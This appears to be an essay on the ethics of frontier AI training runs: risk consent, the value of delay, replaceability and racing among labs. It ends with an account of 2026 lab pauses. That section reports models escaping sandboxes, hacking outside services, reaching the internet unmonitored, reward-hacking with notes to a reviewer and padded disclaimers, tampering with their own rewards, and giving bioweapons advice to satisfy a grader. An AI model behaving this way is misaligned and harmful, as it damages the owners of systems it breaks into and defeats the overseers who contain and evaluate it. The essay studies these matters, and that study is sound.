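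In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk. This right can be overridden if the risk is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of everyone exposed to it. Driving arguably qualifies, since most people endangered by other people's cars also benefit from the roads. A frontier run might qualify if its benefits reached nearly everyone, but at present a few companies choose the risk and have no obligation to share most of the gains.

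Compensation can make up for some of this. The philosopher Endörfer argues that requiring compensation for the harms of highly beneficial activities is likely to be very important to a fair compromise. A lab could compensate a company that its model hacked, but after a large enough catastrophe there would be nobody left to pay. Madeleine Hayenhjelm's *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* treats irreparable harm as a special case for this sort of reason and argues that imposing a risk of it is wrong.

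Imposing a risk may be wrong even if nothing bad happens. Jotwell's *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013) reviews John Oberdiek's theory that imposing a risk is itself wrong, at least when nothing outweighs that wrong. Placani argues in *When the Risk of Harm Harms* that intentionally imposing a risk on people who haven't consented can both wrong and harm them. On these views, the absence of a catastrophe so far does not show that labs were entitled to take the risk.

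In 2025 Häggström asked for democratically legitimate collective consent, not unanimous consent, and in a later essay he asked for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. No existing institution could collect it. Three months of interpretability research would not obtain anyone's consent, so the lack of consent can't by itself justify a three-month delay. It better supports requiring a lower risk than the lab's own staff might accept for themselves.

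### What waiting is worth

An illustrative example shows how much depends on what a lab would learn. Suppose a run has a 1% chance of causing a loss L, and three months of study would find and stop half of the dangerous cases. The expected loss falls from 1% of L to 0.5% of L. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the benefits it forgoes are worth less than 0.5% of L. In general, the lab should wait if

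D < f × p × L

where D is the value of what the delay gives up, p is the chance of disaster, and f is the fraction of dangerous cases that the study would find and stop. If L were a trillion dollars, the lab should be willing to give up as much as $5 billion.

Suppose the study finds almost nothing, so f is 1% instead of 50%. The most the lab should give up drops to 0.01% of L, or $100 million. If f is zero, no delay is worthwhile, however dangerous the run is. A lab that can learn nothing should instead decide whether to cancel the run, based on whether p × L exceeds the run's entire value. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% and that no amount of study would help therefore has a strong argument for cancelling the run, but no argument for pausing it.

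Each further delay is also worth less than the one before. If the first study finds nothing, the remaining chance of disaster is about 0.5%, so a second study that would remove half of that risk is worth about 0.25% of L. A lab that loses 0.3% of L with each three-month delay should therefore wait once and then go ahead with the run. False alarms lower the value of delay further, because they would stop some safe runs.

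The formula resembles a disputed definition of negligence, which compares the probability of a harm times its size with the expected benefit of the activity. The important addition is f, which depends on how the lab uses the delay. In three months, the staff might catch many problems if they test a smaller trial version of the model and try to break the sandbox, but they will catch none if they work on something else.

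Nobody knows these numbers for a real run. Häggström has refused to offer a calculation about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, because he thinks that with uncertainties this large it would add nothing of substance to the argument. The example still shows how two researchers who agree on the danger can reach opposite conclusions about a pause, because only one of them expects the study to work.

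### The comparison with medicines

Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without a settled account of how it works, and they used general anaesthetics long before anyone could explain how they worked. If an unknown mechanism doesn't rule out a drug, it is fair to ask why it should rule out a training run.

One reply is that drug companies can make up for not understanding a drug by testing it in stages. They give it to a few volunteers, then to larger groups, and a regulator reviews the results before it goes on sale. If the drug is harmful, it mostly harms people who took it. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, observes that societal risks tend to be imposed on people, while individual risks are more often chosen. People can't opt out of the risk from a dangerous AI system the way a patient can refuse lithium. Testing may also be less reliable for an AI system,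 because, unlike a drug, it might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

Relying on good data without understanding it can be dangerous in medicine too. *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers* (Dent, 2018) describes a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. This was accurate because hospitals put these patients, who were in greater danger, in intensive care, and the extra attention saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed less care would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered these patients' risk of death.

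The comparison with drugs is a reason against requiring a complete explanation of how a system works before every run, but it doesn't justify a lab going ahead without the safeguards that make an unexplained drug acceptable, such as small trials first and approval by someone who doesn't profit from the result.

### Training is not deployment

A lab can train a model and then decide not to release it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the finished model would cause disaster if released, and the lab would catch four out of five such models before release. Then possible release adds only 0.2 percentage points to the risk of starting the run. Häggström's taxi argument was about release, so it is somewhat weaker as an argument against training.

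A model can also be dangerous before its release. Models already act through tools during RL, and once the company's staff use the model, it may write their code and read their files. Even testing carries some risk. Häggström notes that a lab has to deploy a model internally to test it, and that if the model were dangerously good at manipulating people, the testers would be the first people it could manipulate.

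The distinction between training and deployment would answer most of the objection to a run if models in training could only produce text that nobody read. It answers less as they get more tools and a larger role inside the company. A test can itself do harm, as the Castle Bravo nuclear test did.

### Can behaviour be enough?

Most people trust their colleagues without knowing anything about their neurons, and perhaps labs can come to trust models in the same way. Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* emphasises how powerful a serious science of AI behaviour could be, especially if AI systems do much of the research. Researchers can rerun a model from the same starting point thousands of times with one detail changed, which no psychologist can do with a person.

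In 2023 the safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed testing how well labs understand their models, an idea he returned to in *When can we trust model evaluations?*. He thinks behavioural tests are probably good enough to show what a model can do, but not whether it is aligned. To catch a deceptive model, testers have to outwit a capable system that is trying to pass. It may be easier to avoid producing such a model, so Hubinger would ask developers to show that they understand what kind of model their training produced and why. The requirements would get stricter as models became more capable, and behavioural tests would continue alongside them.

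Understanding how training shapes a system is broader than interpretability. A lab could decode a million features without knowing why training produced them, or it could learn a lot about the effects of its training from controlled experiments without decoding anything. But nobody knows how to test for such understanding. Hubinger considered checking whether a proposed explanation covers the parts of the network needed to produce a behaviour, but worried that the explanation "all of it matters" would pass.

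Another approach is to test how well the decision-makers understand what they are deciding. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that AI can now write a coherent safety case that no human really understands. They propose that the decision-maker personally claim to understand the decision, its framing, the system in its setting and the safety argument. The evidence would be whether that person can explain, reason about and challenge these things, make predictions, and revise their view. The person would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

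This doesn't require a full account of the network, because simplifications are allowed if they are "true enough" for the decision at hand. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and devised the tests for the company's decision-maker. Nobody has taken the tests yet, so there is no evidence that people who pass make better decisions.

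Prediction may be the most useful of these abilities for an RL run. Before the run, its leaders could write down how often they expect the model to cheat on a new set of tasks, and someone else could compare their predictions with the results. Accurate predictions would not prove the model safe, especially if it could be deceptive, but repeated surprises would be a reason to slow down, even without agreement on what understanding is.

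### Learning by building

Some of the knowledge an objector wants may be available only once the system exists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects only moderate progress on safety before researchers have an AGI-ready system to study. Once they can test that system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research, he expects a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for weeks or months and fairly fast progress for about another year. On this view, a lab should build quickly and then pause before full deployment.

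In terms of the earlier example, f is low before the run and high after it. If so, a delay before the run wastes time that would be better spent afterwards. But the plan depends on the model being safe to train and study, and on the lab stopping when it has the most valuable system it has ever built. Bostrom himself says that the value of testing depends crucially on whether decision-makers let the results affect what they do.

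Labs could also learn without a new run by first studying the models they already have but don't understand. A lab that says it must build new models to learn should be able to explain what it learned from the last one and why it needs a larger one now.

### The lives that delay costs

Bostrom also argues directly against waiting. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares humanity to a heart patient who may die from an operation but will die of the disease without it.

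In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, and launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years, which assume that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If superintelligence only raised remaining life expectancy to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33%.

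Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation leaves out future generations and consent. He also doubts that it reflects what people want, since he expects most would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand-year life. Unlike a heart patient who chooses an operation, most people would have this risk chosen for them by a few AI developers. Bostrom partly answered such objections in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, where he said he would not argue that considering only existing people is correct, but thought it might be part of a more plausible view.

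Even in Bostrom's own models, the best policy is usually to pause for months or a few years once an AGI-ready system exists. Launching early is better when safety research is very fast, because a short wait is enough, and usually when it is very slow, because waiting adds little safety. In a version with safety tests, the best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing. This is close to the weak form of the objection, in which a lab waits for evidence.

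The death toll is also a poor measure of the harm from pausing one run. Around 15 million people die in any three months, but a three-month pause would cause that many deaths only if it delayed the cures by three months and the cures would have saved everyone. Delaying one run at one company would probably do far less harm. Bostrom's other warnings are more relevant to a single pause. If a lab stops too early and learns nothing, people may be less willing to stop later, when it would help more.

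### From the lab to one researcher

If a lab goes ahead with a run it ought to have delayed, it is hard to work out how much responsibility most of the contributors bear, because they had no vote on the decision.

Dividing the blame equally among everyone who contributes to a run gives odd results. If a thousand people contribute to a run with Häggström's one-in-a-million risk, and so 8,000 expected deaths, each person's share is eight expected deaths. That is hardly negligible, though it is as doubtful as the original estimate. But with equal shares, the person who replaced a broken cable is as responsible as the person who chose the training tasks, and a lab could reduce everyone's blame by hiring more people.

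Another method is to ask what difference one person makes, which may be very little if someone else would do the same work. Matuschak (2023), in *Ethics of AI-based invention*, was considering whether to design reading software that used language models when someone told him, "you're just not that important". He thought this was basically right about his direct effect, but he expected others to copy his work and investors to follow them, which made his influence larger. He also found it helpful to ask what would happen if everybody followed the same rule. For a training run, the rule might be that anyone may help as long as their own part is small. If everyone followed it, even a dangerous run would have enough staff, because nearly everyone's part is small.

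It makes sense to judge a person's responsibility by what they know and what they can influence. A lead who can postpone a run is much more responsible for it than someone who maintains its software. Recklessness depends on awareness, so two people with the same job can differ in responsibility if only one has seen the worrying test results.

Contributors who don't decide whether to train a system also have duties short of refusing. Dent argues that AI researchers have a personal obligation to reflect on the effects of their work, and that those who can't speak openly to clients should at least be open with the people they answer to. For an RL run, researchers would need to ask what evidence supports going ahead, and to report results that count against it. A researcher who has done this and seen the lab ignore a serious warning has a much stronger reason to refuse than one who only knows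 that nobody understands the model.

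## Does refusing matter if someone else will train it anyway?

A researcher can have a strong reason to refuse a training run and still expect refusing to achieve little, because someone else will do the work. The lab can give it to a colleague, and if the whole lab declines, a competitor can train a similar model. This is called the replaceability argument, and AI labs have made some of the best versions of it.

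### Why cautious people build frontier models

Anthropic builds AI even though it thinks AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values it wants its models to have, the company calls this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than developers who care less about safety.

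*Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains in more detail why Anthropic works with large models. The company argued that some of the worst problems may appear only in systems with near-human abilities. It also argued that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how well those methods work as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only people working with them will be able to produce convincing evidence of the danger. The company admitted that such research could also speed up the release of dangerous technology. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

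Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet.

OpenAI has a similar history. Pachocki writes that around 2017 the company sought far more computing power than it had planned, because it believed this was the only way to be at the frontier and influence what AGI does to the world. He says the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure computer systems and stop rogue agents in real time.

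The argument that someone else will train the model anyway combines three claims: that refusing changes nothing, that it hands the work to someone worse, and that it reduces the refuser's influence. The first fits poorly with the other two. If refusing changes nothing, it can't also put a worse developer in charge, and a researcher who can be replaced that easily probably has little influence to lose. Anthropic's case relies on the second and third claims, so it holds only if refusing makes things worse.

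### What philosophers have made of the excuse

Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because someone else would take it if he didn't. Glover judged acts largely by their consequences, so he couldn't dismiss the excuse outright. But he thought people accept it too quickly, partly because they forget side effects such as the example they set for others.

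Glover also attacked the idea that a contribution too small to notice doesn't count. Suppose 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people are about to eat, each with a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit takes one bowl, each has plainly robbed someone. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone. Glover still counts each bandit as causing a hundredth of each villager's hunger.

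This addresses a contributor whose part is small, but not one whom someone else would replace. A bandit who stays home saves the village 100 beans, but he saves none if a reserve bandit goes in his place.

Derek Parfit discussed a closely related problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which two people shoot a victim at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if that act alone makes no difference. Frank Jackson replied that a group can act wrongly without any one member doing so, because what each person ought to do still depends on the difference they can make. Parfit's case also differs because both people fire, whereas a rival lab that would train a model only if the first lab declined is more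 like someone standing by with a loaded gun. It is less clear that the two labs are acting together.

Parfit also thought it was a mistake to ignore small chances when the stakes are high. Shelly Kagan developed this argument in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), using the example of a butcher who orders chickens in batches of 25. Most customers who buy a chicken have no effect on the next order, but one in 25 triggers a new batch, so on average each purchase leads to one more chicken. Mark Budolfson objected that real supply chains have slack, so the chance that a purchase triggers an order may be much lower than one in 25. Labs have slack too. If a run needs 100 engineers and the lab has 120 who could do the work, the first 20 refusals may change nothing.

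Bernard Williams's case of George, from *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), is probably the closest to a lab researcher's position. George is a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a chemical and biological warfare laboratory. George opposes the work, but the colleague points out that it will go on without him and that the next candidate would pursue it with more zeal. Williams thought a utilitarian would have to tell George to take the job. That advice implies he is as responsible for what the other candidate would do as for what he does himself, and following it would require him to set aside convictions that his life is built around.

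Critics of this view call George's refusal morally self-indulgent, because he avoids taking part while the weapons arrive sooner. Williams answered that a person can act on a conviction without being preoccupied with their own purity. I doubt that argument alone can settle this, and we can learn little from the case about how much harm integrity could justify. The case is also awkward to apply to AI, because George would do good by being less zealous than his replacement, which in a frontier lab would come close to secretly underperforming. The labs' own argument instead depends on a researcher who does the work well and makes the result safer.

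In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz bases accountability on intentional participation in what a group does, rather than on the difference each person makes. Hundreds of bombers took part in the firebombing of Dresden in 1945, and the city would have burned even if any one of them had been absent. Kutz still holds every crew member accountable. John Gardner objected that complicity requires some causal contribution, even if the harm would have happened without it. On either view, "they would have managed without me" is a poor excuse. But complicity requires a wrong to be complicit in, and Kutz's account doesn't settle whether the training run itself is wrong.

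### Do the runs replace each other or add up?

For someone who does care about outcomes, how much refusing matters depends on what the rival would have done if the lab had gone ahead. Two cases illustrate this.

In the first, there will be only one run. If the lab declines, there is a 0.9 probability that a rival does the run instead. The lab's run carries a 1% risk of disaster and the rival's carries a risk q. Declining changes the total risk from 1% to 0.9 × q, which is lower unless q is at least about 1.11% (1% ÷ 0.9). The lab doesn't have to be much safer than its rival for the replaceability argument to succeed.

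In the second case, the rival trains its model whatever the lab does. If each run has an independent 1% risk of disaster, the chance that at least one ends in disaster is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. If the lab declines to train, the risk falls to 1%.

| What the rival does | Risk of the rival's run | Total risk if the lab trains | Total risk if the lab declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the run with probability 0.9 | 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
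| Replaces the run with probability 0.9 | 2% | 1% | 1.8% |
| Trains regardless | 1% | 1.99% | 1% |
| Trains regardless | 5% | 5.95% | 5% |

When the rival trains regardless, declining lowers the total risk even if the rival is very reckless. Both cases fit one rough rule. Declining lowers the risk if

p > (b − a) × q

where p is the risk of the lab's own run, b is the chance that the rival trains if the lab declines, and a is the chance that the rival trains if the lab goes ahead. People who defend frontier work usually offer evidence that b is high. But a rival that is determined to train will have a high a as well, and only the difference counts. "They will do it anyway" is good evidence that the runs add up, which is the situation in which declining helps.

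The second case assumes that the risks are independent, and they may not be. If both runs use the same training method, and disaster happens only if that method is unsafe, then two runs may be no more dangerous than one. Declining would then do neither good nor harm. The second case also leaves out the defence argument, that the lab's model might protect people from the rival's. If the rival's run carries a 5% risk and the lab's own run adds 1%, the lab must cut the rival's risk to about 4% to keep the total risk from rising. If the rival's risk is only 1%, the lab would have to eliminate it entirely.

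An individual researcher's refusal accounts for only part of these effects. Suppose one engineer's refusal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping the run. Where two 1% risks add up, the refusal lowers the total risk by a thousandth of 0.99 percentage points, or about 1 in 100,000. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people alive, that still means about 79,000 fewer expected deaths. Where a rival with a 2% risk is likely to take over, the same refusal raises the total risk by about 1 in 125,000. A smaller chance of stopping the run reduces the size of the effect but doesn't change whether refusing helps or harms.

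The same engineer could also reduce the risk by staying. If her work would remove a thousandth of the run's risk, she does about as much good as by taking a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping the run. Most people would find it very hard to say which number is larger in their own case.

### How close are the competitors?

The objection that someone else will train it anyway is weak if nobody else can do the run soon. In 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make models at or near the frontier. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (September 2026), the newsletter writer Alberto wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that the others would struggle to catch up. He also thought China was too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead.

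Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* is less reassuring. It reports a fear among American labs and policymakers that slowing down alone would give China the lead, because open-weight models there (which anyone can download and run) are closing the gap. Both accounts could be right, since China could be catching up and still be well behind. But both are judgements, not measurements, and the gap probably differs between kinds of task.

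If Alberto is right, Anthropic and OpenAI are each other's most likely replacements. Both can be more careful than some third company, but if each declined to pause because the other is less careful, at least one of them would be wrong.

The followers may also depend on the leaders, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *America First*, a newsletter essay written after a release by the Chinese company Moonshot, argues that coordinated pacing in the United States would very plausibly slow open models elsewhere. Its author calls this speculation. If the argument is correct, a leader that declines a run delays or weakens the follower's next run, and b is lower than it looks.

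Computing power also limits who else could do the training run. Anthropic claims that democracies have a substantial lead in it. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate on the company's behalf, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. This is in slight tension with the argument that a pause would hand China the lead, because the better export controls work, the more time American labs have to be careful.

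### How replaceable is a researcher?

There is no good public measure of how many people could lead a frontier RL run, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, to put pressure on those companies. He says that after a few candidates have done so, the companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. They would have little reason to care if good researchers were easy to find.

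On the other hand, Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, so a lab that loses one can ask others. Pachocki sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made in the course of scaling, and says that progress on them tends to go with access to computing power. If so, a shortage of chips limits a run more than a shortage of ingenuity. AI is also taking over some of the work. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code. This suggests that refusing to write code will put less pressure on labs in the future, though it doesn't mean Claude could replace 80% of the staff.

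The points above apply to people who refuse one at a time. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", which asks Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI development. If even a fraction of them together refused to work on the same run, the lab could not easily replace them. But signing a petition is much easier than refusing to work, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many would refuse.

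### Would a delay buy useful time?

A lab that is ahead can slow down without being overtaken, but only for as long as its lead lasts. Suppose the nearest competitor is six months behind and doesn't change its plans. A three-month pause by the leader delays the next level of capability by three months, but a nine-month pause delays it by only six, because the competitor gets there first. The delay is the shorter of the pause and the lead, so when two labs are level, a pause by one of them gains no time, although it still removes the risk of that lab's run.

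In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that extra time has become more valuable. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, and he compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent them on alignment.

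But he is describing a coordinated slowdown, and one lab's lead is unlikely to last that long. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs a competing lab, doubted that research would slow but suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Keeping a model private might slow followers who would have copied it, but it would not reduce the dangers of training it.

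### What influence and defence require

Anthropic hopes to make the whole industry safer by example, a strategy Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". His story about recruits is some evidence that this works, but he heads the company that benefits. Dubach (2026) points out in *Two Anthropics* that similar safety frameworks at other labs don't prove that Anthropic caused them, because the labs face the same regulatory pressure. To separate Anthropic's influence from that of regulators, someone would need to look for practices that rivals adopted after Anthropic did and that no regulator was asking for.

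The strategy can also make things worse. Amodei admits that a leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore induces others to race to superintelligence as well as to "the top", which he thinks is still far too low. In the worked example, if competition leads the rival to cut corners and its risk rises from 1% to 1.5%, the total risk when both labs train rises from 1.99% to about 2.5%.

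Amodei also says that the Race to the Top works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. This weakens the case for going ahead with any particular run. A lab may need to be near the frontier to have influence, but that doesn't mean it needs to build the next model first.

The defence argument has the same gap. It supports using the best available models to fix security holes, which Pachocki thinks can be done only in a narrow window, but it doesn't by itself justify a larger run. A larger run helps defenders only if current models aren't good enough and the new one turns out to be aligned, which the objector doubts. Pachocki himself warns that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

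The Chinese article *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (roughly "We must not let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us", Huxiu, 2026) calls the position incoherent, since someone who says that his own company must be fastest and that everyone should slow down will only ever do the first. This goes too far, because Pachocki accepts that OpenAI should hold back further scaling when necessary. But the article is useful evidence of how rivals may view a slowdown. It argues that a country that is behind will never catch up if it slows down, and that shared audits and mandatory standards would write the leaders' advantage into law.

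### The prisoner's dilemma

Axios describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose labs A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. In each cell, the first number is lab A's score for that outcome and the second is lab B's. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

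| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whether B slows (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. A lab leader can therefore sincerely want everyone to slow down while continuing to race. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) says there is merit in the complaint that the industry is asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself. In a true prisoner's dilemma, however, that request is reasonable.

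Labs play this game more than once, which gives them more reason to slow down. Suppose each lab slows down as long as the other does, and races forever once the other has cheated. If δ is the chance of another round, a lab that always slows down expects 3/(1 − δ) in total, while one that cheats at once expects 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Slowing down is at least as good if δ is 1/3 or more. But if a lab believes that the next run could give it a decisive lead, it may not expect another round that matters, and the threat of retaliation deters it less. AI that speeds up AI research makes that belief more plausible.

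The labs may also be in a different game. A disaster would hurt the company that caused it along with everyone else, so racing alone might be worth only 2. Slowing down would then be the best response to a rival that slows down, and each lab would mainly need to be sure that the others will do so. Amodei and Altman have both said they want to pace the frontier. That fits this version, but a company hoping to slow its rivals would say the same thing.

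The remedy depends on whether the labs are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. If they mainly need assurance, outside evaluators who can confirm that everyone has slowed down might be enough. In a true prisoner's dilemma, someone also has to punish cheating. Fortune (2026) reports that labs want government-backed guidance that would verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. But Alberto reports that Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

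### Could one lab's closure change the game?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that a lab would refuse quietly. Those who want a frontier company to shut down want it to announce publicly that it doesn't know how to make its technology safe. They hope this would show other labs that coordination is possible, though they don't expect one closure to solve the problem alone.

In the example with a worse rival, the lab's run carries a 1% risk and the rival's carries 2%. The rival takes over with probability 0.9, so a quiet refusal raises the total risk from 1% to 1.8%. The signal from a public closure would have to cut that probability to 0.5 to break even. If the rival would train whether or not the lab did, the closure lowers the risk even if it influences no one else.

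One objection is that the public would draw the wrong lesson, because a loss-making company that closed over safety fears might seem to be making excuses for a failed business. Some who raise it think OpenAI or Anthropic could still get the message across but a smaller lab could not. Another objection is that the most safety-conscious company could no longer do safety research. Advocates answer that it could stop training frontier models and spend its remaining resources on safety research and coordination, using existing models and perhaps negotiating access to newer ones. This would partly meet the objection, but the company would depend on its former competitors for access to the models that worried it most.

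## When have labs delayed training, and why?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their RL training, mainly because their models had reached computer systems that were supposed to be off limits. Neither company paused simply because it couldn't explain how its models worked.

### What stopped, and for how long

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face. They also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI paused some of its RL training for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

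Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside tests. A month later, it described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model got limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. OpenAI announced this three weeks later.

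| What stopped | Trigger | Length | What the lab did before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL on its latest models intended for deployment | The Hugging Face incident | Two weeks | Hardened its research environments and extended monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | The same incident, and signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | Until 28 August; OpenAI gave no start date | Put new safety and security requirements in place |
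| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | 11 days, to 1 October | Attacked its own defences, repaired them, and improved monitoring and shutdown systems |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Claude's unauthorised access to real systems | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | Added a monitor that watches for escape attempts; some environments also needed manual review |

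None of these pauses stopped all of a company's research. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training while it held back the largest run, and it moved safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments first. Anthropic paused particular environments, meaning the tasks, tools and graders that a model trains on. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, a LessWrong post, describes both companies as pausing the parts of their process that they couldn't trust, which is far less than campaigners for a general pause want.

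In their accounts of the pauses, neither company names the people who made the decisions or attributes a pause to employees refusing to work. OpenAI's policy gives its leadership the final say on safeguards, but in its posts about the pauses the company wrote only that "we" acted. An employee who wants to delay the next run therefore can't learn from these accounts whom to persuade or what argument worked last time.

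### What the labs were worried about

The September pause was about containment. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed training. It then said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is weaker than saying no route exists.

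Outsiders have checked only part of this. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

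Better containment partly addresses the worry about harm during training. A secure sandbox limits what a misaligned model can do while inside it, but doesn't reveal what the model has learned or how it will behave once the lab gives it more access.

OpenAI had more than one reason for holding back its largest run. On 18 August the company said it was using smaller training runs and tests to assess how its models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead. An objector seeking a delay would ask for something close to this. But when OpenAI explained the restart two weeks later, it emphasised higher standards for the safety and security of the training environment. It also published encouraging alignment results for Astra, but the run was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI did not say how much evidence it had about those versions or how much it had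 required, so outsiders can't tell whether the run met the condition set in August or OpenAI relaxed it.

Test results mattered too, and OpenAI emphasised one about the model's abilities. Early evidence suggested that Astra might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Such a model is more dangerous if it misbehaves, even if it does so no more often than its predecessors. Sam Altman also said that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

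In an earlier case, OpenAI gave staff limited use of a model trained to work on long tasks, and it failed in new ways that the company's tests had not caught (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring before it restored limited access. However, it paused the use of a finished model rather than a training run.

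### What Anthropic found when it stopped

Anthropic had interrupted its training twice before the summer. In February it saw signs of reward hacking in the RL run for a model called Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training by going back to a copy saved before the model learned these habits, and changed the environments so that it wouldn't learn them again.

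By spring, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of runs. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its training mix for problems such as broken tasks and rewards a model could cheat. It returned those environments to the mix only after fixing them.

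Whether a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on f, the fraction of dangerous cases that the extra time would catch. Anthropic found many flaws during its freeze, so f may be well above zero for problems that begin in the training tasks. But nobody knows how many of those flaws would have led to serious harm. Anthropic also admits that its human reviewers dismissed some monitor warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

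Anthropic then tested what such flaws can cause by training an Opus-class model on 80 real RL environments that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the same model misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations.

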